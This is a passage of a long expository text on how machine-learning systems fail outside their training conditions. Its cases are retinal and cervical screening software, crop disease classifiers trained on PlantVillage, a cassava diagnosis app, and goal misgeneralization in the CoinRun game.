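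The software rejected more than a fifth of the images. Its developers had trained it on high-quality photographs and set it to reject anything much worse. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor lighting. The camera photographs the retina through the pupil, which opens wide only in the dark, so a bright room gives a small pupil and a dim, partial picture.

Under the study's original rules, a patient with an ungradable image had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. This was hard for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses retook photographs or tried to edit them so that the software would accept them, and sometimes this effort was wasted. They were especially frustrated when they believed a rejected photograph showed a healthy eye. A nurse who had hoped the software would confirm this instead had to refer the patient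 for an appointment that seemed pointless.

Slow internet connections were a separate problem because the software ran on a distant server. Each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*, and connections sometimes failed altogether. One nurse told the researchers that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and the clinic had screened only ten of them in the first two hours. With two photographs per patient, uploads would account for at most half an hour of that time. Outages and retakes presumably took much of the rest.

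The fieldwork also recorded successes. When the software did return a result, a nurse could identify a patient with eye disease on the spot and refer them sooner. One nurse screened 1,000 patients on her own.

Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, reported the accuracy study that accompanied the fieldwork. It covered 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The software was 94.7% accurate at detecting sight-threatening disease. Its sensitivity was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the Thai retina specialists who checked every image as a safety measure, and its specificity was almost the same as theirs (95.4% and 95.5%). Both were judged against the diagnoses of a separate panel of specialists.

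These are strong results for recognizing disease, but they are little evidence of how well the screening worked. Staff referred 2,412 patients, or 31.5%, including people with ungradable images or poor vision as well as those with retinopathy. Yuan and Lee (2022), commenting on the study in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, point out that it did not establish whether instant results make patients more likely to attend a referral, and that a specialist may not be available to those who do.

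### The model, the gate or the clinic

In the accuracy study of the Thai deployment, the software did at least as well on sight-threatening disease as the specialists who were reading the same patients' images. If the disease model lost any competence in the move to Thai clinics, the loss was small. The study doesn't support the press coverage in 2020, which treated the deployment as a case of high laboratory accuracy that disappeared in real life.

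The gate is harder to judge because it should reject unreadable images. It makes a mistake only when it rejects an image that a competent person could have graded. In Brant and colleagues' study of the same software in India, the software rejected 947 photographs (20.9%) as ungradable for retinopathy, while ophthalmologists rejected 596 (13.1%). Even if the software also rejected all 596, the ophthalmologists could read the other 351, or 37% of its rejections. The software also rejected more photographs than the 674 in which it found moderate or worse retinopathy. Since clinics referred patients for either reason, poor photographs could easily have become the main reason for referral.

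Brant and colleagues explain that the developers chose this strict cutoff for the gate to protect the accuracy of the disease model, and that each institution could in principle have its own. A strict gate improves the sensitivity and specificity reported in published studies, but the extra referrals burden patients and clinics.

People also disagree about which images are readable, so there is no natural cutoff to aim for. In an urban remote-screening programme, the share of images that human readers called ungradable ranged from 3% to 27%, according to *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers*. The same paper reports that about half of patients with ungradable images have a significant eye problem, which is a reason not to dismiss these referrals as needless. One such problem is cataract, a clouding of the lens, which is common in poorer countries and often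 spoils the photograph, according to *Impact of targeted diabetic retinopathy training for graders in Vietnam*. In the Indian sample, the software rejected 32.5% of images from people over 60 and 14.9% from younger people. An unreadable image is therefore some evidence of disease, and a study that drops such images leaves out many of the patients who most need an eye doctor.

Much of the harm in Thailand came from what happened after the software rejected an image, and people could change that without changing the software. In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, Beede (2020) describes how the team amended the study's rules so that eye specialists reviewed ungradable images alongside the patient's medical records, instead of every such patient being sent to see a specialist. Clinics can also take better photographs. In India, staff took up to three of each eye and used pupil-widening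 drops if none was good enough. Such drops cut the share of patients with at least one ungradable eye from 31.0% to 11.4% in *Diagnostic test accuracy of diabetic retinopathy screening by physician graders*, a study at a large medical clinic.

The famous failure came mainly from the clinic and its rules. An overly strict image-quality check made it worse, and the disease model had little to do with it. Beede and colleagues describe a tension between the image quality the model required and the quality an under-resourced clinic could produce. Running a few hundred ordinary clinic photographs through the check and counting the rejections would easily have revealed this before deployment.

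The software's later history fits this diagnosis. Google licensed the model to three companies, Forus Health, AuroLab and Perceptra, which aim to provide 6 million free screenings in India and Thailand over ten years, according to Google's *How AI is making eyesight-saving care more accessible in resource-constrained settings*. *Google Research at The Check Up* (Hassidim and Chou, 2026) reports more than one million screenings by March 2026, with partners in India, Thailand and Australia. This is the company's own count, and it shows that clinics found ways to use the software, but it doesn't measure how many people kept their sight because of it.

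### When bad photographs pass the gate

A gate is a trained model, so it can misgeneralize too. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* tested a commercial Zeiss product developed using photographs taken through widened pupils. In the study, field workers went from house to house in 20 regions of India and photographed 20,489 eyes with a handheld camera, without drops to widen the pupils.

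The gate caught only 65% of the unreadable eyes and passed the other 35% to the disease model, which graded them as if they were readable. It also rejected readable eyes, which made up 41% of its rejections. The product correctly labelled 63% of the eyes that had disease serious enough to refer. The gate may have rejected some of the other 37% as ungradable, which would still have led to a referral, but any that the product labelled healthy were silent failures.

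Better-matched training data seem to help a great deal. *Using deep learning to detect diabetic retinopathy on handheld non-mydriatic retinal images* describes a model trained on such handheld photographs, taken by field workers in India, with a sensitivity of about 94%. The two studies were not a controlled comparison, but the result makes it unlikely that handheld photographs contain too little information to detect the disease.

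### Automated visual evaluation of the cervix

Cervical cancer kills about 250,000 people a year, roughly 90% of them in low- and middle-income countries, according to *Reproducible and clinically translatable deep neural networks for cervical screening* (Ahmed, Befano and colleagues, 2023). Nearly all cases begin with a persistent infection by human papillomavirus (HPV). The cancer develops slowly, which gives clinics time to find and treat precancer, the abnormal tissue that can turn into it. In many poorer countries, health workers screen by eye, applying dilute acetic acid (essentially vinegar) and looking for patches that turn white. This method is cheap but unreliable, even when experts use it. *Cross-Dataset Evaluation of Deep Learning Networks for Uterine Cervix Segmentation* cites a figure of only 56.8% agreement among 20 expert examiners.

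Automated visual evaluation (AVE) uses an image classifier to make this judgement. Liming Hu and colleagues introduced it in 2019, using photographs from a long-running screening study in Guanacaste, Costa Rica. The photographs dated from 1993 to 2001, according to *Deep learning in image-based breast and cervical cancer detection*. The first results suggested that software might replace visual inspection.

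Desai, Befano and colleagues (2021), in *The development of "automated visual evaluation" for cervical cancer screening*, explain why early scores for such systems can mislead. One classifier had an AUC of 0.94 on the images its developers had used to tune it, but 0.86 on held-out images from the same study. The score fell even without a change of camera, because the model had partly fitted the peculiarities of its own data.

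Changing the camera made AVE perform worse. AVE compares patterns of pixels, which differ between devices, so a model trained on one device tended to work well only on that device. No version yet worked across all of them. Desai and colleagues recommended that programmes use a dedicated camera, with a model trained on its images, until someone solved the problem. This advice is awkward for a tool that appeals because it could run on a cheap phone, since manufacturers replace their phones every year or two.

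AVE also had no gate to reject unusable images. Desai and colleagues used photographs from Nigeria to test a version trained on images from an enhanced mobile phone. It returned "negative" for a badly blurred photograph, one that did not show the opening of the cervix, and one that did not show a cervix at all. A health worker would have seen the same result as for a healthy patient. Developers have since built such gates. *Ensemble Deep Learning for Cervix Image Selection* (2020) describes one that removes smartphone pictures in which too little of the cervix is visible.

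A gate cannot catch every such error. In older women, the area where most of these cancers start often moves up inside the cervical canal, out of the camera's view. Desai and colleagues show one such case, a photograph that the software classified as negative although the woman had precancer. A photograph like this might be sharp and still not show the area where the cancers start.

#### Checking the answer against itself

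Silent failures are hard to find because someone has to know the right answer to spot them. Testing repeatability can reveal some of them without that knowledge. If a health worker takes two photographs of the same cervix a few seconds apart and the software classifies one as normal and the other as precancer, at least one result must be wrong, even if no biopsy has shown which. Desai and colleagues found that small changes in the position of the camera or the patient could produce such reversals, especially in ambiguous cases.

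Ahmed and colleagues rebuilt AVE around this test. They collected 17,013 images of 9,462 women from five studies, taken on several devices, and compared many ways of training a classifier. They discarded the designs that gave inconsistent results on repeat photographs before comparing the rest on accuracy. They also added a third category between normal and precancer, so that an ambiguous cervix could be classed as intermediate instead of switching between the other two.

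Accuracy still depended heavily on the training method. Normal images far outnumbered precancers, and designs that did not correct for this typically classed 40.6% of precancers as normal. Removing some of the normal images from training cut this to 13.8%. The final model's classification switched between normal and precancer on only 0.69% of image pairs. Combined with the patient's HPV type, the model had an AUC of 0.89 and put 3.4% of women at the wrong extreme. These are large improvements, but the test images came from the same five studies as the training images.

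Results from Zambia were less consistent. *Validation in Zambia of a cervical screening strategy including HPV genotyping* (2023) retrained AVE for a new phone, a Samsung J8, and compared the results from two photographs taken at the same visit. The two results agreed for 79% of the 920 women. For 23 women (2.5%), the software classified one photograph as normal and the other as precancer, more than three times the rate that Ahmed and colleagues reported. Of the 245 women with a precancer result on at least one photograph, only 170 had it on both. A clinic that took only one photograph would have treated some of the other 75 differently depending on which of the two it took.

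Repeatability is also a weaker test than it looks, since a model that called every cervix normal would be perfectly repeatable. A more demanding test is accuracy on a device and a population that the developers have not used. Hu, Mwanahamuntu and colleagues (2024), in *Internal validation of Automated Visual Evaluation (AVE) on smartphone images*, tested the method in a prospective study in Zambia, but an internal validation uses test images from the same source as the training images. Much of the wider field has weaker evidence. For example, *Automated analysis of digital medical images in cervical cancer screening* (2024) lists one classifier with a reported accuracy of 99.4% on a dataset of 50 images. Desai and colleagues warned in 2021 that companies were already selling products like AVE with little evidence that they worked.

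### What a refusal costs

Where no specialist checks the results, silent failure is more dangerous than visible failure, mainly because it can continue for so long. About 1% of women in a general screening population have precancer, so a health worker who screens 20 women a day would see one case a week on average. If the software missed half of these cases, the health worker would see a positive result every two weeks instead of every week, and could easily attribute the difference to chance. The cancers would appear years later, probably at a different hospital. By contrast, if an image check rejected a fifth of all photographs, patients would complain the same morning.

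Richer health systems look for silent errors by paying people to recheck some of the negative results. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* describes an evaluation in England in which human graders looked at every eye image that the software marked as diseased and a random 10% of those it cleared. When disease is rare, it takes many rechecks to find a few errors. If 1% of women have precancer and the software misses half of them, about one negative result in 200 is wrong. An expert would have to recheck around 1,000 negative results to find five mistakes, and the places that most need such an audit have the fewest people who could do it.

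A refusal protects a patient only if it leads to a better examination, and few of the patients whom staff referred in the north Indian clinics are known to have had one, so software should not necessarily refuse whenever it is in doubt. Suppose a share *a* of patients see a specialist after an ungradable result, and a larger share *b* do so after a positive result. If the software has sensitivity *s* on poor images, answering gets more people with disease to a specialist than refusing does whenever *s* × *b* is greater than *a*. If one in seven attends after a refusal and one in three after a positive result, a sensitivity of 43% is enough. These attendance figures are only illustrative, and the calculation leaves out the harm of telling the other 57% of patients with disease that they are healthy, which may keep them from coming back when their sight starts to fail. Still, if almost nobody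 can reach a specialist, refusing to grade poor photographs mostly leads to missed diagnoses.

Desai and colleagues saw that in both kinds of screening, a programme must weigh the risk of acting on an imperfect image against the risk that a referred patient never returns. The best solution is usually to make rejected images easy to resolve. Taking a second photograph in a darker room takes a few minutes, and a remote specialist can review a rejected image without the patient having to travel. Running the software on the device itself, as Desai and colleagues insist for AVE, lets the nurse learn that a picture is unusable before the patient leaves.

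## Shortcut learning: crop disease models that read the background

Software that screens photographs of the cervix lost accuracy on new cameras because it had learned pixel patterns that differ between devices. Such incidental details do more damage when they also differ between sick and healthy cases in the training data, because a model can then score well by detecting them instead of the disease. The usual example is a group of models that diagnose crop diseases from photographs of leaves. They scored 99% on photographs like those they were trained on and about 31% on others. A common explanation is that they had learned to recognize the background, but the evidence supports only part of this.

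### Many rules with the same score

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but is irrelevant to the task. Suppose a collector photographs every blighted leaf on a black sheet and every healthy leaf on a grey one. The colour of the sheet is a shortcut. The rules "blighted if there are brown lesions" and "blighted if the sheet is black" both classify every photograph correctly. Testing them on a held-out fifth of the photographs can't distinguish them, because the sheets match the diagnoses there too. The rules give different answers only for a photograph that breaks the pattern, such as a blighted leaf on a grey sheet.

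This is a simple case of underspecification, in which many different learned rules fit the training data equally well but give different results on other data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, apply the term to a training pipeline, which here means the data, the type of model and the training procedure together. A pipeline is underspecified if it could return many models whose expected error on new cases from the training distribution is close to the lowest possible. This is harmless if the models all behave alike in use. If they do not, the developers cannot use a held-out test to pick out the model they want, because the test measures only that error. The model they get may depend on the random seed, an arbitrary number that sets, among other things, the model's initial connection strengths.

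D'Amour and colleagues showed this with eye screening. They trained ten models to detect diabetic retinopathy in photographs from the United States and India, changing only the random starting values for the last stage of training. They then tested the models on a type of camera missing from the training data. The models' AUCs varied more on the new camera than on the ordinary test set, and the smaller number of new photographs (287 against 3,712) did not explain the extra variation. In two of the models, a given score meant nearly the same chance of disease for every familiar camera, but not for the new one. A clinic with the new camera would have received a better or worse model by luck, and the developers' usual test could not have shown which.

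The eye experiment shows that the models differed, but not what each relied on. An experiment with language models links the random seed to a specific shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of one model, differing only in their random seeds, to rate how similar two sentences are. All of them matched human ratings about equally well. The researchers then checked whether each version rated "a nurse is walking" as closer to "a woman is walking" than to "a man is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between this preference and the real share of women in each profession was 0.7 in some versions and only 0.3 in others, so the strength of the shortcut was largely a matter of chance.

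Models learn some shortcuts because using them improves the score, not by chance. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The doctors may have known things that the photographs did not show, so the ink may have carried extra information that a model needed to get the best possible score on those data. Retraining with another random seed would not have fixed this. Retraining can therefore help find the cause of a failure. If every retrained model fails in the same way in a new place, the shortcut probably improves the score on the training data. If only some fail, a model can learn a better rule from the same data, and the developers need a further test to select it.

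### From 99% to 31%

Photographs of crop disease were scarce when the PlantVillage project released a large free collection in 2015. It has about 54,300 images of single leaves from 14 crops, sorted into 38 classes such as "tomato, late blight" and "tomato, healthy". According to *A Survey of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the collectors plucked each leaf, laid it on a black or grey sheet and photographed it with one model of digital camera in sun, cloud or shade. They presumably often photographed leaves with the same disease in the same few sessions, on the same sheet and in the same light.

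Mohanty, Hughes and Salathé (2016) trained image classifiers on the collection in *Using Deep Learning for Image-Based Plant Disease Detection*. The best one correctly identified the crop and its condition in 99.35% of held-out images. Many leaves appear in several photographs, so Mohanty and colleagues kept all known photographs of the same leaf together in either the training set or the test set. This prevented the model from succeeding just by remembering a leaf.

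They also worried about shortcuts from the start. They noticed that some parts of the collection had a strong colour cast, and they made two altered copies of the collection, one in greyscale and one with the background removed and the colour casts corrected. The same type of model, trained and tested on these copies, scored 98.0% on the greyscale images and 99.2% on the images without backgrounds. A model evidently did not need the background to score well on PlantVillage.

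Mohanty and colleagues then tested their models on two sets of photographs from elsewhere, of 121 and 119 images, gathered from web searches and from sources such as agricultural advisory services. The best models scored 31.4% and 31.7%. Guessing at random among 38 classes would score 2.6%, so some of what the models had learned carried over. A farmer usually knows which crop is in the field, and when they supplied the crop for the first set, accuracy rose to 47.8%, against 22.5% for guessing. Later papers often describe these images as field photographs, which is only loosely true. The abstract of their April 2016 preprint gave the 31.4% figure next to the 99.35%, but the abstract of the version published that September gave only the 99.35%.

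The model that scored 31.4% was trained on leaves with the backgrounds removed. Its training images did not include the black and grey sheets, so reliance on those sheets cannot explain its failure. The cluttered surroundings in the web photographs may have caused the errors, or the model may have relied on something in the leaf pixels that was peculiar to PlantVillage. Mohanty and colleagues expected that more data, with more variety, would be enough to raise accuracy substantially.

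### Eight pixels

In *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset*, Noyan (2022) suspected that more data would not be enough, because the dataset might be biased. To measure the bias, Noyan reduced every PlantVillage image to eight pixels, one from each corner and one from the middle of each side. These pixels show the sheet and the light and contain no information about disease. Noyan then trained a random forest, a fairly simple model that combines many decision trees, to predict the class from these pixels alone.

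The model classified 49.0% of held-out images correctly. As a control, Noyan repeated the experiment on handwritten digits, where the edge of the image should be unrelated to the digit. Accuracy was 11.7%, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

Noyan compares the eight-pixel model's 49.0% accuracy on PlantVillage with 2.6%, the score from guessing evenly among the 38 classes. That comparison is too generous to the model, because the classes differ greatly in size. PlantVillage has 5,507 images of orange leaves, all with the same disease, according to *AgriPath* (Mooraj, Pantazopoulos and Suglia, 2026). A model that always named that disease would be right about 10% of the time. The eight-pixel model still did almost five times as well, so the finding stands.

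Noyan's experiment shows that PlantVillage contains a usable shortcut, but not that any particular network relies on it. The random forest received only eight background pixels, whereas a neural network that receives the whole photograph can use the sheet, the lesions, the shape of the leaf or any mixture of them. A network with 99% accuracy must get about half of its correct answers from something other than those eight pixels, although it could get some of those answers from the rest of the background.

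Noyan argues that removing the background does not solve the problem, because the bias comes from how people took the photographs. A cloudy afternoon changes the colour of the leaf as well as the sheet. To check this, Noyan trained models on a single number, the blurriness of the picture. They predicted the class with 11.7% accuracy when blur was measured on the whole image, 10.8% on the background and 10.0% on the leaf alone. These results are weak evidence, since always answering "orange" would score about 10%. The colour casts that Mohanty and colleagues found are better evidence that the leaf pixels reveal which session a photograph came from.

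### Swapping the background

To prove that a model relies on a shortcut, researchers have to change the shortcut, keep the disease the same and see whether the diagnosis changes. In the two-sheet example, they would photograph blighted leaves on the grey sheet and healthy leaves on the black one.

| Photograph | Model that uses the lesions | Model that uses the sheet |
|---|---|---|
| Blighted leaf on black, as in training | Blighted | Blighted |
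| Healthy leaf on grey, as in training | Healthy | Healthy |
| Blighted leaf on grey | Blighted | Healthy |
| Healthy leaf on black | Healthy | Blighted |

Researchers could digitally cut out a leaf from one of PlantVillage's 38 classes, *a*, and paste it onto a background from another class, *b*. A model that still predicts *a* for nearly every choice of *b* relies on the leaf, while one that predicts *b* relies on the background shortcut. A model that uses both will sometimes predict *a* and sometimes *b*, and the share of *b* predictions measures how much the background matters.

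To show that the model reads the background, its errors have to go towards the class that the background came from. A drop in accuracy on strange backgrounds would not be enough, because an odd picture can also confuse a model that uses the lesions. Cutting and pasting also creates artifacts around the edge of a leaf, so the researchers should paste some leaves onto other backgrounds from their own class. If accuracy falls there as well, the pasting itself is causing errors.

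Digitally swapping the background doesn't change the light on the leaf, so it would miss a model that relies on how a leaf looks on a cloudy afternoon. Photographing the same leaves again, on each sheet and in each kind of light, would test for reliance on either the sheet or the light. D'Amour and colleagues use the term contrastive evaluation for tests that change one aspect of an input and compare the outputs. Researchers who study goal misgeneralization run a similar test in the video game CoinRun by moving the coin from its usual place.

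Molhi, Gupta and Algumaei (2026) come closest to running such a test on PlantVillage, in *Background Bias Assessment and Mitigation in Plant Disease Detection Using EfficientNet-B0*. They used 20,638 images of tomato, potato and pepper leaves in 15 classes. After training a model normally, they trained it further on an equal mixture of original images, leaves on plain black, and leaves on blurred random noise. On held-out images, it then scored 98.97% with the originals, 96.62% with leaves alone and 23.58% with backgrounds alone.

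The second figure is good evidence that this model does not need the background. The third is harder to interpret. It is well above the 6.7% expected from guessing each class equally often, and above the 15.5% that a model would get by always naming the largest class. But the cut-out left a leaf-shaped hole in each picture, and the outline of a leaf helps to identify the crop. Molhi and colleagues calculate a "background bias coefficient" from the results, (98.97 − 23.58) / 98.97 = 0.76, and infer that about 76% of the model's predictive ability comes from the leaf. This does not follow, because the score on backgrounds alone measures what the model can do with only the background, which may differ from what it uses when it can see both the leaf and the background.

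They also tested a model trained to ignore backgrounds, so the result is weak evidence about the many ordinary PlantVillage models. They left swaps with realistic backgrounds to future work. It is therefore plausible but unproven that ordinary crop disease models rely on the background, even though the test that could settle this is easy to run.

### Whether newer models close the gap

Mohanty and colleagues used convolutional networks, which process an image by combining information from small neighbouring patches. Vision transformers, a later design, can relate any part of an image to any other part. Vision-language models are trained on huge numbers of images paired with text, and these images are far more varied than those in any crop collection. Two recent comparisons tested whether these differences help outside the laboratory.

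Both use the F1 score, which combines positive predictive value *v* and sensitivity *s* as 2*vs* / (*v* + *s*). The score is high only when *v* and *s* are both high. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of all the classes, so a rare disease counts as much as a common one.

Benabbas, Brahimi and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Plant Disease Diagnosis*, trained models on PlantVillage's potato leaves to distinguish early blight, late blight and healthy plants. They tested the models on 945 photographs from a farmers' app, from Africa and Peru, and from the internet. Three convolutional networks had macro-F1 scores between 30% and 34%, about the same as random guessing, which would score about 32% given the mix of classes in the test. Four vision transformers scored between 35% and 61%. The best result, 66%, came from CLIP, a vision-language model that measures how well an image matches a written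 description. Benabbas and colleagues gave it no training on plants, only descriptions such as brown spots with yellow halos.

The results also varied widely between copies of the same model. Benabbas and colleagues trained each network five times, leaving out a different fifth of the PlantVillage images each time. The copies of one convolutional network, EfficientNet-B0, scored from 14% to 48% on the field photographs. We would expect such a spread from underspecification, although the copies differed in their training images as well as their random seeds.

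CLIP's success depends on how many answers it must choose from. When Mooraj and colleagues had a larger version of CLIP choose among 65 combinations of crop and condition, again without training on plants, its macro-F1 was 14%. In their main experiment, they trained and compared seven models using images of 16 crops, sorted into laboratory and field photographs. The last three columns of this table give macro-F1 in per cent.

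| Model | Type | Trained on laboratory images, tested on laboratory images | Trained on laboratory images, tested on field images | Trained on both, tested on field images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 96.7 | 4.3 | 69.9 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | Convolutional | 97.5 | 6.3 | 74.6 |
| SigLIP | Matches images to text | 94.9 | 13.5 | 72.9 |
| CLIP | Matches images to text | 95.8 | 11.0 | 74.5 |
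| SmolVLM-500M | Writes text about images | 94.5 | 18.3 | 68.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Writes text about images | 88.8 | 23.8 | 74.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Writes text about images | 94.1 | 24.6 | 78.4 |

The newer models narrow the gap. When trained only on laboratory images, the best vision-language model scored 24.6% in the field, about four times as high as the best convolutional network but still far too low for a farmer to rely on. The choice of training images mattered much more than the choice of model. Adding field photographs raised every model to around 70% or more, and ConvNeXt-Tiny, trained on field photographs alone, reached 78.8%, which matched the best result of the much larger Qwen model.

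The scores of 4% and 6% exaggerate the collapse because training only on laboratory images included no examples of some diseases in the field test. The laboratory sources covered only four conditions of rice, for example, while one field source covered ten. This probably hurt the convolutional networks most, since a vision-language model may have already learned the name of a disease missing from its crop training. The vision-language models were also small by the standards of 2026, and a stronger one might do better.

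Mixing in field photographs can create a new shortcut. Noyan describes a well-known extension of PlantVillage in which 18 of the 58 classes had only field photographs and 28 had only laboratory ones. A model could rule out many diseases just by recognizing a laboratory sheet. Mooraj and colleagues' collection has some of the same imbalance, which may inflate the scores in the last column. For 12 diseases with a balanced mix of images, they found field scores of 82% for the convolutional network, 79% for the model that matches images to text and 82% for the one that writes text. For eight diseases with mostly laboratory images, the scores were 72%, 72% and 77%. The type of model made little difference where there were enough field photographs and somewhat more where there were few.

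Further training on a modest number of field photographs has limited benefit. In the student project *Using Transfer Learning to Adapt MobileNet for General Plant Disease Detection*, Goel started with a small PlantVillage model that scored 34.6% on a collection of uncontrolled photographs. Of four methods for further training on about 1,900 such photographs, the best raised the score to 51.7% and the other three made the model worse.

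### A cassava app in East Africa

None of these experiments tested a product that farmers use. Farmers do use PlantVillage Nuru, a free phone app that diagnoses cassava diseases offline. It shares its name with the leaf collection, but its developers trained the cassava model on photographs from fields in Tanzania. Its results therefore can't show whether the black and grey sheets mislead a model, but they do show how a model performs when its training images come from roughly where it is used.

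*A Mobile-Based Deep Learning Model for Cassava Disease Diagnosis* (Ramcharan, McCloskey and colleagues, 2019) tested an early version of its model on 120 leaves in a Tanzanian field. Each leaf had cassava mosaic disease, cassava brown streak disease (both viral) or damage from green mites. Half of the leaves had pronounced symptoms and the rest had mild ones. The test was easier than ordinary use because the researchers wiped the leaves clean and shaded them with an umbrella on sunny days. The model marked each diseased leaflet it found and displayed a diagnosis only if its confidence was at least 85%.

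| Photographs | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out test images, pronounced symptoms | 94% | 68% | 0.79 |
| Field test, pronounced symptoms | 92% | 39% | 0.54 |
| Field test, mild symptoms | 75% | 17% | 0.26 |

When the app named a disease on a leaf with pronounced symptoms, it was still nearly always right, but it missed many more diseased leaflets. A model that had learned a misleading background would more likely have named the wrong disease. This pattern looks more like lower confidence scores on unfamiliar images, and a lower threshold might have caught some of the missed cases. Ramcharan and colleagues recommend that developers adjust sensitivity for field conditions.

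The failures on mild cases have a different explanation. The developers chose training photographs with the clearest symptoms, hoping the model would also recognize milder disease. It did not do so for mosaic, where sensitivity in the field fell from 34% for pronounced symptoms to 4% for mild ones. Severe mosaic twists the leaf, but mild mosaic often does not, and Ramcharan and colleagues suggest that the model had come to depend on the distorted shape. A twisted leaf is a real symptom, so this is not strictly a shortcut, but it fails in the same way. The feature predicted the disease in every training photograph and was missing from many of the plants that farmers need to catch early. Growers control these viruses by pulling up infected plants while they are young and taking cuttings only from healthy ones.

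Mrisho, Mbilinyi and colleagues (2020), in *Accuracy of a Smartphone-Based Object Detection Model, PlantVillage Nuru*, compared a later version with the people it was meant to help. They took 170 photographs of leaves from a Tanzanian farm, and ten cassava researchers agreed on a diagnosis for each. Nuru gave the same diagnosis for 65% of the photographs. Agricultural extension agents, who advise farmers, scored between 40% and 58%, and farmers scored between 18% and 31%.

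The comparison probably understates what the farmers know. They saw each photograph on a projector for 15 seconds and had to write down a code, whereas in a field they could turn the leaf over and look at the rest of the plant. Nuru also had an advantage, because researchers at the same institute had labelled its training images and may have passed on their habits of diagnosis. Even so, its lead over the farmers is too large for these two factors to explain easily. An app can be much less accurate than it was in its developers' tests and still be better than the advice most farmers can get.

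Mrisho and colleagues also found that Nuru was more accurate when it checked several leaves per plant. In a separate test on 50 plants, they pointed the phone at six leaves of each plant, three near the top and three near the bottom, and Nuru's diagnoses matched the experts' 74% to 88% of the time. Checking more leaves makes the app more likely to find a clear symptom, which helps a model that misses many cases but seldom raises a false alarm. It also makes a false alarm on a healthy plant more likely, and only five of the 50 plants were free of symptoms, too few to measure how often that happens.

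## Goal misgeneralization and the test a field case must pass

Suppose a crop disease model has learned to identify diseases by the colour of the sheet behind the leaf, and someone then changes the sheets. We could describe the model as having lost its skill, or as still reliably doing what it learned to do. The second description sounds like goal misgeneralization, in which a system stays competent but pursues an unintended goal. Researchers first demonstrated this failure in programs that play simple video games, and the term's two main definitions differ on how far it applies beyond such programs.

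### CoinRun

The best-known example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) takes actions and receives numerical rewards, and the training algorithm adjusts it towards actions that earn more. One of the games in the paper was CoinRun, where the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin ends the level and earns a reward of 10, which is the only reward in the game.

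During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The levels varied too much for the agent to succeed by memorizing a sequence of moves, and it learned to reach the coin reliably. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still got past the enemies and obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going to the right-hand end had required the same moves on every training level, so the rewards could not favour one goal over the other. Training had underspecified the goal, just as it can underspecify a labelling rule.

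Langosco and colleagues next trained a series of agents with the coin in a random place on some of the training levels. They counted capability failures, where the agent died or got stuck, separately from cases where it reached the end of the level but missed the coin. Random placement on just 2% of levels made these misses much rarer, and higher shares helped more. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins spread over only the last fifth of each level could collect them anywhere.

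An agent that ignored coins would still bump into some, so both groups also measured how often an agent hit an invisible coin. In the original experiment, the agent missed the visible coin less often than the invisible one, so the coin had some influence on it. In the replication, the agent earned almost the same reward whether the coin was visible or not.

These results do not show which unintended goal the agent had learned, because "go right" and "go to the wall" lead to the same behavior on every ordinary level. Langosco and colleagues distinguished the two by letting the agent pass through the final wall. In all 114 cases where it got that far, the agent went through and kept moving right, so "go right" is the better description. The same network also estimates future reward, and the training algorithm uses that estimate to judge the agent's actions. The estimate peaked just before the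 wall, so two parts of one network had learned different substitutes for the coin.

### The formal definition: agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as occurring when an agent in an environment that differs from its training environment earns low reward because it continues to act capably yet appears to optimize a different reward function. They call the training reward function, *R*, the intended objective, and the one the agent appears to optimize, *R*′, the behavioural objective.

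"Capably" is hard to judge here because skill normally shows up as reward, and a failing agent earns little. Langosco and colleagues therefore ask whether a goal explains the agent's movements better than a fixed set of reactions does. They take this comparison from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018), which describes any system in two ways, as a device that maps inputs to outputs and as an agent that chooses its outputs to maximize some function.

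Let τ be a trajectory, the sequence of situations and actions that an observer records. The probability of τ under each description is an average over everything the description allows:

- p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ given *R*) × η(*R*), summed over all the reward functions *R* that the system might be optimizing
- p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ given *d*) × η(*d*), summed over all the devices *d* that it might be

The weights η represent how plausible each reward function or device was before anyone watched the system. A policy is an agent's learned rule for choosing actions. Formally, a policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new environment is low and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average over its trajectories there.

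A small example shows how the agent description can give a record of behavior a higher probability than the device description. Imagine a robot on an open grid of 25 squares that makes 20 moves from 20 different squares, each a step closer to the top right corner. If every mapping from squares to the four possible moves is equally plausible, the device description gives each move a probability of 1/4, or (1/4)²⁰ for the whole record. Under the agent description, any of the 25 squares could be the goal, so the right one has a probability of 1/25. Given that goal, at most two moves are equally good from any square, so each observed move has a probability of at least 1/2. The whole record then has a probability of at least (1/25) × (1/2)²⁰, which is about 42,000 times higher than under the device description.

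Langosco and colleagues calculated both quantities for several policies in a small grid world. The table gives −log p, so a smaller number means a better explanation.

| Behaviour after the change | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |
| Walks to where the goal used to be | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Follows a memorized route and otherwise moves at random | 72 | 69 | 0.067 |

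The policy in the second row misgeneralizes. Its movements look as purposeful as the successful policy's, and only its low reward distinguishes the two. The third policy has a capability failure.

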